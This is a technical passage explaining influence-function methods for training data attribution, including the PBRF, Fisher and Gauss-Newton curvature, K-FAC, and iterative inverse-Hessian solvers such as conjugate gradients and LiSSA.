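The original derivation gives no reason to expect that influence scores computed with G + λI, at parameters where training happened to stop, will predict the effect of removing an example. Experiments have seemed to show that they predict it poorly. In 2020, Basu, Pope and Feizi compared influence scores with leave-one-out retraining and concluded that the scores are fragile in deep networks. Bae and colleagues also found little agreement with retraining from scratch. For five networks trained on handwritten digits, the Pearson correlations between predicted and actual changes in test loss ranged from −0.55 to 0.45.

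Their reply is that the damped score accurately answers a different question. They define the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) as the parameters that minimise a modified objective. Let θˢ be the parameters at which training stopped. The objective is

(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ) + εL(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

The first term replaces the training loss and penalises changes in the model's outputs on the training data. Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a convex function rises above its tangent. With uᵢ for the current outputs on example i, uᵢˢ for the outputs at θˢ, and ℓᵢ for the loss as a function of the outputs,

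Dᵢ(θ) = ℓᵢ(uᵢ) − ℓᵢ(uᵢˢ) − ∇ℓᵢ(uᵢˢ)ᵀ(uᵢ − uᵢˢ).

For squared error, ½(u − y)², this simplifies to ½(uᵢ − uᵢˢ)², which does not depend on the label. This term therefore trains the model on its own earlier predictions. If the small network stopped at (0.5, 0.5), its target for this term would be 0.25 instead of 1.

The second term gives extra weight ε to the loss L(θ) of the example of interest, as in the original derivation. The third term penalises movement of the parameters themselves, and the damping λ sets its strength.

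When ε = 0, the other two terms are both zero at θˢ and cannot be negative anywhere, so θˢ is an optimum of this objective even if training had not converged. The derivation of the influence score can therefore start from there, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* sets out with the implicit function theorem. The second derivative of Dᵢ has the same two parts as that of any loss. However, the part that would contribute to R contains the derivative of Dᵢ with respect to the outputs, which is zero at θˢ. What remains is exactly G, and the third term adds λI, so

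dθ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹g.

The damped Gauss-Newton score is thus the exact derivative, at ε = 0, of the PBRF's effect on the measurement. It is an approximation for any finite change in weight, since the PBRF may not be linear in ε.

### Where the disagreement with retraining comes from

Bae and colleagues used the PBRF to divide the disagreement between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. They removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and went from retraining to the influence estimate by changing one thing at each step. The table gives the average distance between the outputs before and after each change. The three models are a small fully connected network trained on FashionMNIST clothing images, a convolutional network (ResNet-20) trained on handwritten digits, and a two-layer transformer trained on text. Their outputs have different scales, so values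 are comparable only within a column.

| Source of disagreement | Change at this step | Clothing | Digits | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retrain from θˢ instead of the original initialization | 2.97 | 4.43 | 57.9 |
| Proximity gap | Add the penalty on moving the parameters | 0.39 | 4.06 | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence gap | Replace the training loss with the Bregman term | 0.41 | 4.94 | 61.7 |
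| Linearization error | Replace the PBRF with its first-order approximation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.0 |
| Solver error | Compute the inverse approximately | 0.01 | 0.00 | 3.3 |

The first three sources account for most of the disagreement, and each comes from a change in the quantity being estimated. Only the last two are errors in estimating the new quantity, the PBRF. The influence estimates therefore correlated much more strongly with the PBRF (0.81 to 0.99 for the five digit classifiers) than with retraining. In logistic regression, where the classical assumptions hold, all five sources were close to zero.

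A separate experiment supports their explanation of the non-convergence gap. If a network has not converged, further training changes its outputs even if no example is removed. Bae and colleagues therefore continued training twice, once with the full data and once without the example, and took the difference between the outputs. On four datasets, the Pearson correlation between this difference and the influence scores was 0.52–0.92, up from 0.05–0.44 without the correction, so much of the scores' apparent failure came from the longer training.

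Accepting this defence means no longer claiming that influence estimates predict the result of retraining from scratch. The choice of λ also changes the quantity being estimated, because a larger λ keeps the PBRF closer to the trained model. In tests on a digit classifier, more damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. High agreement with the PBRF can therefore show that a calculation is accurate, but not that its result is useful.

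Answering the substitute question is good enough for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled data. Bae and colleagues mislabelled some of the training digits and ranked all of them by each image's influence on its own loss. The top 20% of the PBRF ranking contained over 80% of the mislabelled images, and influence scores performed similarly. The substitute is more doubtful for other purposes. Grosse and colleagues expect the PBRF to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits inside a network, and they leave open how well it captures the phenomena they ultimately want to understand. The linearization error also grew sharply when Bae and colleagues removed larger fractions of the data, and computing the LDS often involves removing half.

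### Influence on a distribution of trained models

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* still uses retraining as the target, but because training is random, the score has to predict how the whole distribution of trained models changes when an example is missing. Removing an example can change the spread of the models' outputs as well as their average. In a one-dimensional regression from the paper, removing one data point moved the average prediction most, while removing another moved it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

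The argument for influence scores follows a single run of stochastic gradient descent. Let r be the derivative of the current parameters with respect to weight taken off the example. At each step,

r_new = (I − ηH_batch) r + η g_batch,

where H_batch is the Hessian on the current batch and g_batch is the example's contribution to the batch gradient, which is zero if the example is not in the batch. Each contribution then decays in later steps at a rate set by the curvature, as in the two-parameter bowl. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, r approaches H⁺g plus a component along directions in which the Hessian is zero. H⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the Hessian at whichever local minimum the run reaches.

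The proof does not require a convex loss or a unique minimum. Different runs may end at different minima, each with its own Hessian and gradient. Shifting every trained model by its own H⁺g/N gives approximate samples of the models that training without the example would have produced. A second proof derives the same shift by assuming that the parameters follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which low-loss parameters are exponentially more likely, and letting the probability concentrate on the global minima.

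Even so, the first proof needs several assumptions. The learning rate must decay suitably, and training must run long enough and converge quickly enough near the minima. The example's gradient must have no component along flat directions, or r diverges. It also diverges if the run ends at a saddle point, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. The influence score also omits the component of r in flat directions, which may depend on the whole history of the run.

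In a test on the concrete-strength data, that omission did little harm because the query gradient lay almost entirely outside the flat directions. The changes predicted by influence scores correlated with those predicted by following the training run, and the correlation reached about 0.9 late in training and was higher with smaller learning rates. Both predictions rely on derivatives, so their agreement does not test how well either predicts the effect of removing a large group of examples.

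The result is also about the pseudo-inverse of the Hessian at a local minimum, whereas most researchers use (G + λI)⁻¹ at parameters where training stopped before reaching one. The two give similar scores if R is small, λ is well below the non-zero eigenvalues that matter, and the gradients have almost no component in flat directions. There is little reason to expect all three conditions to hold for a large language model that has not converged.

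## How the Fisher matrix links influence scores to the natural gradient

For a network that outputs class probabilities, G usually equals the Fisher matrix F. Multiplying a gradient by F⁻¹ gives the natural gradient, which Shun-ichi Amari described in 1998 as a better direction for training. An influence score computed with F is the effect of taking one natural-gradient step on the training example. Researchers who train neural networks had been approximating the inverses of matrices like G for years before Koh and Liang applied influence scores to these networks, so attribution researchers can borrow approximations of F⁻¹ from optimisation. However, an approximation that trains networks well may still give poor influence scores.

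### Steepest descent measured by predictions

A gradient step lowers the loss as much as possible for a given distance moved. Ordinary gradient descent measures that distance by the length of the parameter change δ, which depends on the units of the parameters. The natural gradient instead measures it by how much the model's predictions change, usually using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old probabilities p and the new ones p′. This divergence is the average of log p(y) − log p′(y) over labels y drawn from p. It is zero when p and p′ are the same and positive otherwise.

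Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, sets out how F comes in. The divergence is zero at δ = 0 and cannot be negative, so δ = 0 is a minimum and the expansion has no first-order term. Its second-order term contains the average of −∇² log p over labels drawn from the model. Differentiating log p twice gives

−∇² log p = ∇log p ∇log pᵀ − ∇²p/p.

The last term averages to zero, because weighting it by p and summing over labels gives the second derivative of the total probability, which is always 1. What remains is the Fisher matrix, and after averaging over the training inputs we have

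KL ≈ ½δᵀFδ, with F = E[∇log p ∇log pᵀ].

For example, suppose a model has one parameter z and predicts "yes" with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Its Fisher matrix F is the single number p(1 − p). When p = 0.5, F is 0.25, and raising z by 0.1 produces a divergence of about 0.00125 between the old and new predictions. When p = 0.99, F is 0.0099, and the same step produces a divergence of about 0.00005.

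To find the natural-gradient step with learning rate η, we minimise gᵀδ + δᵀFδ/(2η), which balances lowering the loss against changing the predictions. Setting the derivative to zero gives δ = −ηF⁻¹g. In *A Stable Whitening Optimizer for Efficient Neural Network Training*, Frans, Levine and Abbeel (2025) give the general rule that if a matrix M defines the distance, the steepest direction is M⁻¹g up to scale. When M is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary gradient.

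Nouy and Somacal (2026), in *Natural gradient descent with momentum*, caution that the natural gradient is the steepest direction only locally, so a finite step along it can be far from the best step. This matters a lot for training, which takes finite steps, but it adds no new restriction to influence scores, which are derivatives and already hold only for small changes.

### Why F equals G for a classifier

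∇log p is Jᵀ times the derivative of log p with respect to the outputs u, so F = E[JᵀF_outJ], where F_out is the average outer product of those output derivatives. F therefore has the same form as G = E[JᵀH_outJ], and the two are equal if F_out equals the output Hessian H_out.

Most classifiers turn their outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, pₖ = exp(uₖ)/Σⱼ exp(uⱼ), and use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the log-probability of the label y. As a function of the outputs, this loss is −u_y + log Σⱼ exp(uⱼ). Its derivative is p − e_y, where e_y has a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere. Its second derivative is diag(p) − ppᵀ, which does not depend on the label. If we draw labels from the model, e_y has mean p, so the average outer product of p − e_y with itself is the covariance matrix of e_y, which is also diag(p) − ppᵀ.

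We can check this with two classes and probabilities (0.7, 0.3).

| Sampled label | Probability | Output derivative | Outer product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | (−0.3, 0.3) | 0.09 × [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] |
| 2 | 0.3 | (0.7, −0.7) | 0.49 × [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] |

The average is 0.21 × [[1, −1], [−1, 1]], since 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The output Hessian diag(p) − ppᵀ is the same matrix, with 0.7 − 0.49 = 0.21 on its diagonal and −0.21 off it.

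The output derivatives average to zero over sampled labels: 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. The discarded part of the Hessian, R, is proportional to these derivatives, so it would also average to zero if the training labels were sampled from the model. Martens points out that F is the average Hessian of the loss over labels sampled from the model, while H uses the dataset's labels. The PBRF removes R in a similar way.

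Martens proves the equality for a wider class of losses, including squared error, which corresponds to a Gaussian distribution with fixed variance. The softmax must be treated as part of the loss, not the network, because this choice changes G. One exception to the equality is a network that predicts both the mean and the log variance of a Gaussian. Its loss is not convex in those outputs, so the usual definition of G fails, but F still exists and has no negative eigenvalues.

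### Why the labels must come from the model

The empirical Fisher uses the same formula with the labels from the dataset. If the true label in the example above is 1, only the first row of the table counts, and the result is 0.09 instead of 0.21. More generally, if a two-class model assigns probability p to the correct label, the example contributes p(1 − p) to F and (1 − p)² to the empirical Fisher.

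| Probability of the correct label | Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.98 |

The empirical Fisher is small where the model is right and large where it is wrong, regardless of the loss's curvature there. Suppose that examples with p = 0.99 depend on one parameter, and equally many examples with p = 0.01 depend on another in the same way. F gives both parameters the same curvature, but the empirical Fisher gives the second about 9,800 times as much. Without damping, it would shrink the scores of the badly predicted examples by that factor relative to the others, even though those are the examples an investigator looking for label errors wants to find.

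In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) argue that the name "empirical Fisher" is misleading, because the matrix uses labels that do not come from the model's distribution and so is not a sample estimate of F. The two matrices do converge near the end of training, as defenders of the empirical Fisher often argue, if the model's probabilities match the real frequencies of the labels. For example, if 70% of the inputs that received (0.7, 0.3) had label 1, the empirical average would be 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 again. But this requires a model that can represent the true distribution and enough data for the model's size. Large networks can fit nearly every training label, which drives each example's gradient, and therefore the empirical Fisher, towards zero. With squared error, F does not shrink, because it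 does not depend on the size of the errors.

High accuracy does not guarantee that the matrices agree either. Kunstner and colleagues found that the empirical Fisher could be badly wrong even at the minimum in logistic regression problems whose data did not fit the model's assumptions. The classifiers in those cases were at least 85% accurate, while the classifier for which the two matrices agreed was only 73% accurate.

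They also used both matrices to train linear models on three standard datasets. The empirical Fisher worked well on one. On another, its steps had roughly the right direction but the wrong size, and on the third they pointed almost opposite to the natural gradient. Martens gives a simple example of wrong step sizes. For the loss ½θ², the gradient is θ and F is 1, so a natural-gradient step with η = 1 reaches the minimum. The empirical Fisher is θ², so the step becomes −1/θ, which is −10 at θ = 0.1.

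Methods based on the empirical Fisher have nevertheless trained many networks successfully. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that these methods may adapt to gradient noise by taking smaller steps where the noise is large. Attribution doesn't involve noisy steps, so this benefit doesn't obviously apply to it.

Estimating the correct matrix need not take more computation, because sampling one label per input from the model gives an unbiased estimate of F. In the two-class example, each sample contributes either 0.09 or 0.49, and the average over many such inputs approaches 0.21. But some software for K-FAC, a widely used approximation of F, uses the dataset's labels, as did the 2018 paper that introduced its successor, EK-FAC. When reusing an optimiser's code for influence scores, it is worth checking where the labels come from. The matrix's name is not a reliable guide, because some statisticians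 call F the "empirical Fisher" when its inputs come from a dataset. Kunstner and colleagues worry more about using the wrong matrix outside optimisation, where it can lead to false conclusions and not just slower training.

### An influence score as a natural-gradient step

Suppose we take one natural-gradient step on a single training example, starting from the trained model. The parameters move by −ηF⁻¹g, so to first order the measurement changes by

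−ηqᵀF⁻¹g.

This is the influence score times −η. When η = 1/N, the product equals the estimated effect of adding a second copy of the example. TracIn does the same calculation for an ordinary gradient step and gets −ηqᵀg.

Damping adds a penalty (λ/2)‖δ‖² on movement of the parameters. Minimising ηgᵀδ + ½δᵀFδ + (λ/2)‖δ‖² then gives the step −η(F + λI)⁻¹g. *Second-Order Optimization*, a chapter of Grosse's course notes, describes this as an approximate way to improve the loss on the current batch while keeping both the predictions and the weights close to their current values. The PBRF balances the same three aims for a batch of one example. An optimiser limits the change in predictions so that a step on one batch does not undo what the network learned from earlier batches, while in an influence score the other training examples impose this limit.

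Grosse illustrates the two penalties by updating a small regression model on one example. When he penalised only changes in the weights, which corresponds to using the gradient dot product, the fitted curve moved everywhere. When he penalised only changes in the predictions, the curve formed a narrow spike at the example. With both penalties, it changed smoothly and only near the example.

The step itself is also useful, not just its dot product with q. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) add up the steps for a group of examples and use the curvature of the measurement to estimate how the examples' effects interact. They compute the steps with a damped Gauss-Newton matrix and EK-FAC. On six combinations of dataset and model, their estimates matched the results of retraining without the group substantially better than plain sums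 of influence scores did.

### What optimisers and attribution need from the inverse

Since the two calculations need the same product F⁻¹g, a method built for one can be used for the other. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced K-FAC to make natural-gradient training practical, with updates that take only several times as much computation as ordinary gradients. Grosse and colleagues later used EK-FAC for influence scores. However, the two uses have different requirements for the approximation.

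An optimiser changes the parameters at every step, so its matrix soon goes out of date. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) describes the standard compromise for K-FAC, which is to recompute the inverses periodically and reuse the old ones in between. But in tests of Shampoo, a related optimiser, Frans and colleagues found that training always diverged if the inverses were reused for more than 25 steps.

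Attribution uses a single set of parameters, so it can fit the matrix once and reuse it for every query. This justifies spending much more compute on the fit. K-FAC suits this well because the memory and compute needed to store and invert its matrices do not grow with the amount of data used to estimate them.

Optimisers also tolerate a biased inverse. For any matrix A with only positive eigenvalues, a small enough step along −Ag lowers the loss, because the rate of change, −gᵀAg, is negative. A poor choice of A slows training, but the next step starts from a new gradient. Grosse notes that even a very crude approximation of the inverse Hessian can speed up training substantially.

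An influence score has no such guarantee, because it combines two different gradients. For example, suppose the training gradient is g = (1, 1), the query gradient is q = (1, −1), and the two approximate inverses are diag(1, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 1). Preconditioning with either one lowers the training example's own loss at the same rate, since gᵀAg is 1.5 in both cases. But the influence score qᵀAg is 0.5 with the first and −0.5 with the second, so whether the example appears to help or harm the query depends on which approximation is used.

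Wang and colleagues observe that extra computation in training is often better used for more steps than for a more accurate inverse. For attribution, they recommend using it to make the inverse more accurate, which raised the LDS in their experiments. More computation cannot remove EK-FAC's bias, because the bias comes from the form of the approximation.

The two uses also differ in how one can choose the damping. After each step, an optimiser can compare the actual fall in the loss with the fall predicted by its quadratic approximation. A common rule, which Grosse describes, raises λ by half if the actual fall is less than a quarter of the predicted one and lowers λ by a third if it is more than three quarters. Attribution involves no such step, so this comparison is unavailable, and the nearest equivalent is a compute-intensive retraining test.

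### Why K-FAC may work for other reasons

Benzing (2022) argues in *Gradient Descent on Neurons and its Link to Approximate Second-Order Optimization* that K-FAC trains networks well for reasons other than closeness to the natural gradient. If he is right, K-FAC's record in training is not evidence that its inverse is accurate. He compared K-FAC with exact natural gradients, which are efficient to compute when F comes from a small enough set of examples. On two image datasets, K-FAC reached a training loss about 10 to 20 times lower than natural gradients that used the exact F of each batch.

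K-FAC may have had an advantage because it averages its estimates over many batches and so uses more data. Benzing therefore gave both methods the same data, and K-FAC still performed better. He then cut the training set to 1,000 images so that he could compute the gradient, F and its inverse exactly. K-FAC outperformed the exact natural gradient, which in turn outperformed ordinary gradient descent. K-FAC's omission of the terms between layers doesn't explain its advantage either, because K-FAC also performed better in a one-layer network, which has no such terms.

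Benzing traced the advantage to damping. For each layer, K-FAC multiplies two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. Standard damping adds λ to the eigenvalues of the product, but K-FAC optimisers usually damp the two matrices separately. If an eigenvalue of the input matrix is 10 and one of the gradient matrix is 0.001, standard damping with λ = 0.01 gives 10 × 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.02. Separate damping values of 1 and 0.01, whose product is also 0.01, give (10 + 1) × (0.001 + 0.01) ≈ 0.12. When Benzing switched K-FAC to standard damping, it trained about as well as ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

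Benzing's explanation is that separate damping makes the gradient matrix almost a multiple of the identity, which leaves mainly the input matrix. A method that uses only the input matrix changes the weights so that each neuron's output moves along its own gradient, which Benzing calls gradient descent on neurons. The input matrix contains no derivatives of the loss, so it does not measure the loss's curvature. In his tests, K-FAC made equal or better progress per step without the gradient matrix.

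*Studying K-FAC Heuristics by Viewing Adam through a Second-Order Lens* (2023) also examines how much heuristics such as damping account for the success of these optimisers. However, K-FAC is provably accurate in some special cases, though the two below don't resemble large language models. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) notes that K-FAC equals the Hessian for linear networks with squared loss. *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2019) proves that K-FAC can match the exact natural gradient's training performance in very wide two-layer ReLU networks, if one first transforms the inputs in a particular way.

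Benzing tested only optimisation, judged it mainly by training loss, and found one setting in which K-FAC did slightly better than gradient descent on neurons. His experiments do not show that K-FAC's matrix is too far from F for attribution. But because the exact natural gradient trained more slowly than K-FAC, training speed, fast or slow, is weak evidence of how close a matrix is to F. Grosse and colleagues add λ to each layer's whole curvature matrix. This standard damping removed K-FAC's advantage in Benzing's tests, but it is also the damping in the formula (F + λI)⁻¹.

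## Why the exact inverse is out of reach and what iterative solvers offer

Computing an influence score requires only the product (G + λI)⁻¹q, not the inverse matrix itself. Iterative solvers find this product by repeatedly multiplying G by a vector. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a few gradients and doesn't require storing G. More steps can in principle bring the result as close to the exact product as we like, but nearly flat directions can take many thousands of steps, and the solver has to start again for every query.

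### The cost of inverting the matrix directly

A model with p parameters has a curvature matrix with p² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. For a billion parameters, the matrix has 10¹⁸ entries, which occupy 4 exabytes at four bytes each. Inverting it takes about 10²⁷ operations, or about 30,000 years on a processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. Even computing the entries takes about Np² operations for N training examples, or 10²⁴ for a million examples. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces grammatical knowledge to training sentences, still describes the exact calculation as infeasible for large language models.

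The product we need is much smaller. If we call it s, it is a vector with one entry per parameter, which takes up 4 gigabytes for a billion parameters. It is the solution of the linear system

(G + λI)s = q,

and we can solve such a system using only products of G with vectors.

### Multiplying by the Hessian without forming it

The Hessian-vector product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. We can estimate it by taking a small step ε forwards and backwards along v and comparing the gradients of the average loss at the two points:

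Hv ≈ (gradient at θ + εv − gradient at θ − εv) / 2ε.

The loss ½(100a² + b²) has gradient (100a, b). With v = (1, 1) and ε = 0.01, the gradients at εv and −εv, on either side of the minimum, are (1, 0.01) and (−1, −0.01). Their difference divided by 2ε = 0.02 is (100, 1), which is exactly Hv.

In a real network, higher derivatives distort the result if ε is too large, and rounding errors dominate if it is too small, because the two gradients are then almost equal. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) estimates that the best achievable error is around 10⁻⁵ with 32-bit numbers and 10⁻² with the 16-bit format bfloat16. Barak Pearlmutter's 1994 method avoids choosing ε by differentiating the gradient calculation itself, and it takes only as much computation as a few gradients.

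A similar calculation gives Gv. We find how fast the network's outputs change along v, multiply by the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and pass the result back through the network as in an ordinary gradient calculation. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (Klochkov and Liu, 2024) does this with three forward passes and one backward pass. In the two-weight network at (0.5, 0.5), moving along v = (1, 0) changes the output at a rate of 0.5. The second derivative of the squared error is 1, so we multiply 0.5 by 1 and then by the output's derivatives, (0.5, 0.5), to get (0.25, 0.25), which is the first column of G.

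### Solving for the query first

Because G is symmetric, we can solve for s once per query and take the dot product sᵀg with every training gradient g. Preconditioning each g before taking its dot product with q would instead take ten million solves for ten million training examples. Koh and Liang solved for s first, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains. Preconditioning the training gradients takes fewer solves when there are fewer training examples than queries. Klochkov and Liu compared 25 training images with 500 test images, so they solved for the 25 training gradients.

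The dot products also take computation, which a better solver does not reduce. Wang and colleagues point out that searching the whole dataset for influential examples requires a gradient for each example, which amounts to a backward pass over all the training data. These gradients do not depend on the query, so *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) proposes storing them for reuse.

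### Conjugate gradients

Solving (G + λI)s = q is equivalent to minimising ½sᵀ(G + λI)s − qᵀs, because the gradient of this function is (G + λI)s − q. The conjugate gradient method, which Hestenes and Stiefel published in 1952, minimises the function along one direction at a time, choosing each direction so that a step along it does not undo progress made along earlier ones. *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (2026) describes conjugate gradient as the typical method for computing exact inverse products.

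For the matrix with eigenvalues 100 and 1, no damping and q = (1, 1), the solution is (0.01, 1). The first step goes to (0.0198, 0.0198), and the second reaches the solution. In exact arithmetic, the method never needs more steps than the matrix has distinct eigenvalues. The matrix for a large network may have billions of them, so the method has to stop much earlier.

Solvers commonly stop once the residual q − (G + λI)s, which is zero at the solution, is small enough. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026), which computes a similar product for a different purpose, stops when the squared length of the residual falls below 1% of that of the original vector, or after 20 steps. For influence scores, this rule can stop the solver far too early. Suppose G + λI is diagonal with eigenvalues 1 and 0.001, and q = (1, 0.05). The solution is (1, 50),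 but conjugate gradients satisfies the 1% rule after one step, at about (1, 0.05). The second component is too small by a factor of 1,000, but its eigenvalue is so small that the error adds only 0.05 to the residual.

Conjugate gradients also works badly with mini-batches, as Wang and colleagues note. It builds each direction from the previous ones, assuming that the matrix stays the same, but every new batch gives a different estimate of G. Suppose half of the training data has curvature 200 along a and 0 along b, and the other half has 0 along a and 2 along b. The averages are still 100 and 1. If the first step uses the first half and the second step uses the other, the method returns (0.01, 0.51) instead of (0.01, 1). Using one fixed batch removes the inconsistency but gives the solution for that batch's curvature. Using all the data at every step gives the right matrix, but each step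 requires several passes over the dataset.

### LiSSA and the Neumann series

Koh and Liang used LiSSA (Linear-time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm), which takes a new batch at every step. It is based on the geometric series

1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …,

which converges if a is between 0 and 2. The matrix version is the Neumann series. Applying it to α(G + λI), where α is a step size, leads to the update

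s_new = s − α[(G_batch + λI)s − q].

This is gradient descent on the same quadratic function that conjugate gradients minimises. Each step depends only on the current s, not on earlier directions, so later steps can correct an error that one batch introduced. Some code omits the α in front of q, so it converges to s/α, which changes the size of the scores but not their ranking.

Starting from s = 0, after J steps the solver has on average recovered a fraction

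1 − (1 − α(σ + λ))ᴶ

of the solution along an eigenvector with eigenvalue σ. Wang and colleagues give the condition α < 1/(σ_max + λ), where σ_max is the largest eigenvalue of G. This keeps 1 − α(σ + λ) between 0 and 1, so the error shrinks steadily in every direction. If α is more than twice this limit, the error along the steepest direction grows at every step.

The table shows the fraction recovered with α = 0.5 and no damping.

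| Eigenvalue | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 39% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99.3% |

Ten steps are enough to recover the solution along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, but a thousand steps recover only about 39% of it along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.001. In a real network, the largest eigenvalue may be around 1,000, so the step size has to be below 0.001, and reaching the same 39% takes 500,000 steps.

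LiSSA needs memory for only a few vectors the size of the model, but each query requires a separate solve with its own sequence of products.

### Stopping early acts like extra damping

After J steps, the solver has multiplied the component of q along eigenvalue σ by

[1 − (1 − α(σ + λ))ᴶ] / (σ + λ).

If α(σ + λ) is small, (1 − α(σ + λ))ᴶ is close to exp(−αJ(σ + λ)). In steep directions this exponential is almost zero, so the multiplier is 1/(σ + λ), as it should be. In very flat directions the exponential is close to 1 − αJ(σ + λ), so the multiplier is about αJ, whatever the eigenvalue. Wang and colleagues replace the expression with a simpler one that has the same two limits:

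1 / (σ + λ + 1/(αJ)).

Stopping after J steps of size α therefore acts roughly like adding 1/(αJ) to the damping. With α = 0.5 and J = 1,000, the extra damping is 0.002. In a direction with eigenvalue 0.001, this approximation gives a multiplier of 333, compared with 394 from the actual iterations and 1,000 from the exact inverse. For small step sizes, the approximation is never more than about 23% below the actual multiplier.

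The extra damping can be much larger than the chosen λ. With λ = 0.0001, running 1,000 steps at α = 0.01 adds 0.1, so the effective damping is about 1,000 times the intended value. Two papers that report the same λ may therefore have quite different scores if their step sizes or step counts differ.

### Why small batches can make LiSSA diverge

A step size that is safe for the average curvature can still be too large for individual batches. Suppose there are 100 directions, and each training example has curvature 100 along one of them and none along the others. If the examples are spread evenly across the directions, the average curvature is 1 in each, so α = 0.5 satisfies the usual condition. With one example per batch, an average of 99 steps out of 100 leave the error along a given direction unchanged, and the remaining step multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 100 = −49. These factors average 0.5,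 so the error averaged over many runs shrinks. But their squares average 25, so the error in a single run can become enormous.

Klochkov and Liu derive a minimum batch size of about twice the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one, under an assumption about how much batches vary. The minimum is 200 in this example and about 100 images for ResNet-18, an image classifier on which they tested the rule. In that test, scores from batches of 10 converged more slowly than those from batches of 100 or 200, even after averaging ten runs. Above the minimum, sampling noise remains however long the solver runs, but larger batches or averaging repeated solves can reduce it.

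They also estimated suitable settings for three language models, using random projections to find the largest eigenvalue.

| Model | Parameters | Largest eigenvalue of G | Maximum step size | Minimum tokens per batch | Minimum steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 780 | 0.001 | 30 | 500 |
| Llama 1 | 7 billion | 1,600 | 0.0005 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 5,600 | 0.0002 | 200 | 2,000 |

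A single passage of text contains enough tokens for a batch, and the step counts look manageable because they assume λ = 5, which is very heavy damping. The mean eigenvalue for Llama 1 was about 0.000006, so its seven billion eigenvalues add up to about 40,000, and at most 8,000 of them can exceed 5. In all other directions the multiplier is between 0.1 and 0.2, so the score weights them almost as a dot product would. Reducing λ to 0.005 would require about a thousand times as many steps.

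Correcting only the steepest directions may still be useful. Klochkov and Liu took ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each, and compared the gradients of all 20 on OPT with λ = 5. Preconditioning lowered the similarity between unrelated sentences, so the paraphrases stood out more clearly. They tentatively suggest that the steepest directions represent general features of language, such as sentence structure, which most texts share. The test did not involve retraining.

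### Signs that a solver has failed

A solver always returns a vector, even one far from the solution, and the resulting list of influential examples doesn't show how close it is. Checking this requires repeating the calculation with different settings.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| s keeps growing or overflows | Step size too large, batches too small, or negative curvature | Reduce α, enlarge the batches, or replace H with G |
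| Rankings change with more steps or a different step size | Flat directions have not converged | Run longer or increase λ |
| Rankings change with a new random sample of batches | Sampling noise | Enlarge the batches or average several solves |
| Rankings almost match the dot product | Too few steps or too much damping | Run longer or reduce λ |

The last sign is especially likely when the code starts from s = q, as Koh and Liang's does, because the initial scores are then exactly the dot products. Tuning can also be difficult. When Wang and colleagues ran these iterations on four datasets, the best step size ranged from 0.01 to 1, and the LDS was very sensitive to it. Their method, ASTRA, speeds up the iterations with an approximate inverse.

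Wang and colleagues also cite public comparisons in which LiSSA-based scores did worse than plain dot products. Stopping early is unlikely to explain this alone, since it gives scores somewhere between the dot product and the fully preconditioned score. Noise from small batches and, when the solver uses H, negative curvature are more plausible causes. A thousand undamped steps with α = 0.5 multiply the query gradient's component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue −0.01 by about 14,600, compared with 99 for an eigenvalue of 0.01, so one direction of negative curvature can determine the whole ranking. These comparisons are therefore weak evidence against preconditioning unless the experimenters showed that their solver had converged.

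### What is feasible for large models

Granziol and Juarev computed Hessian-vector products for models split across many processors. For a Qwen language model with 32 billion parameters, one product on a batch of 64 sequences took about 9 seconds on eight GPUs. At that rate, a solve with 1,000 steps would take about two and a half hours per query, although smaller batches would shorten it. They say their method makes exact inverse products possible at this scale, but their experiments cover only Hessian-vector products and the eigenvalues of H.

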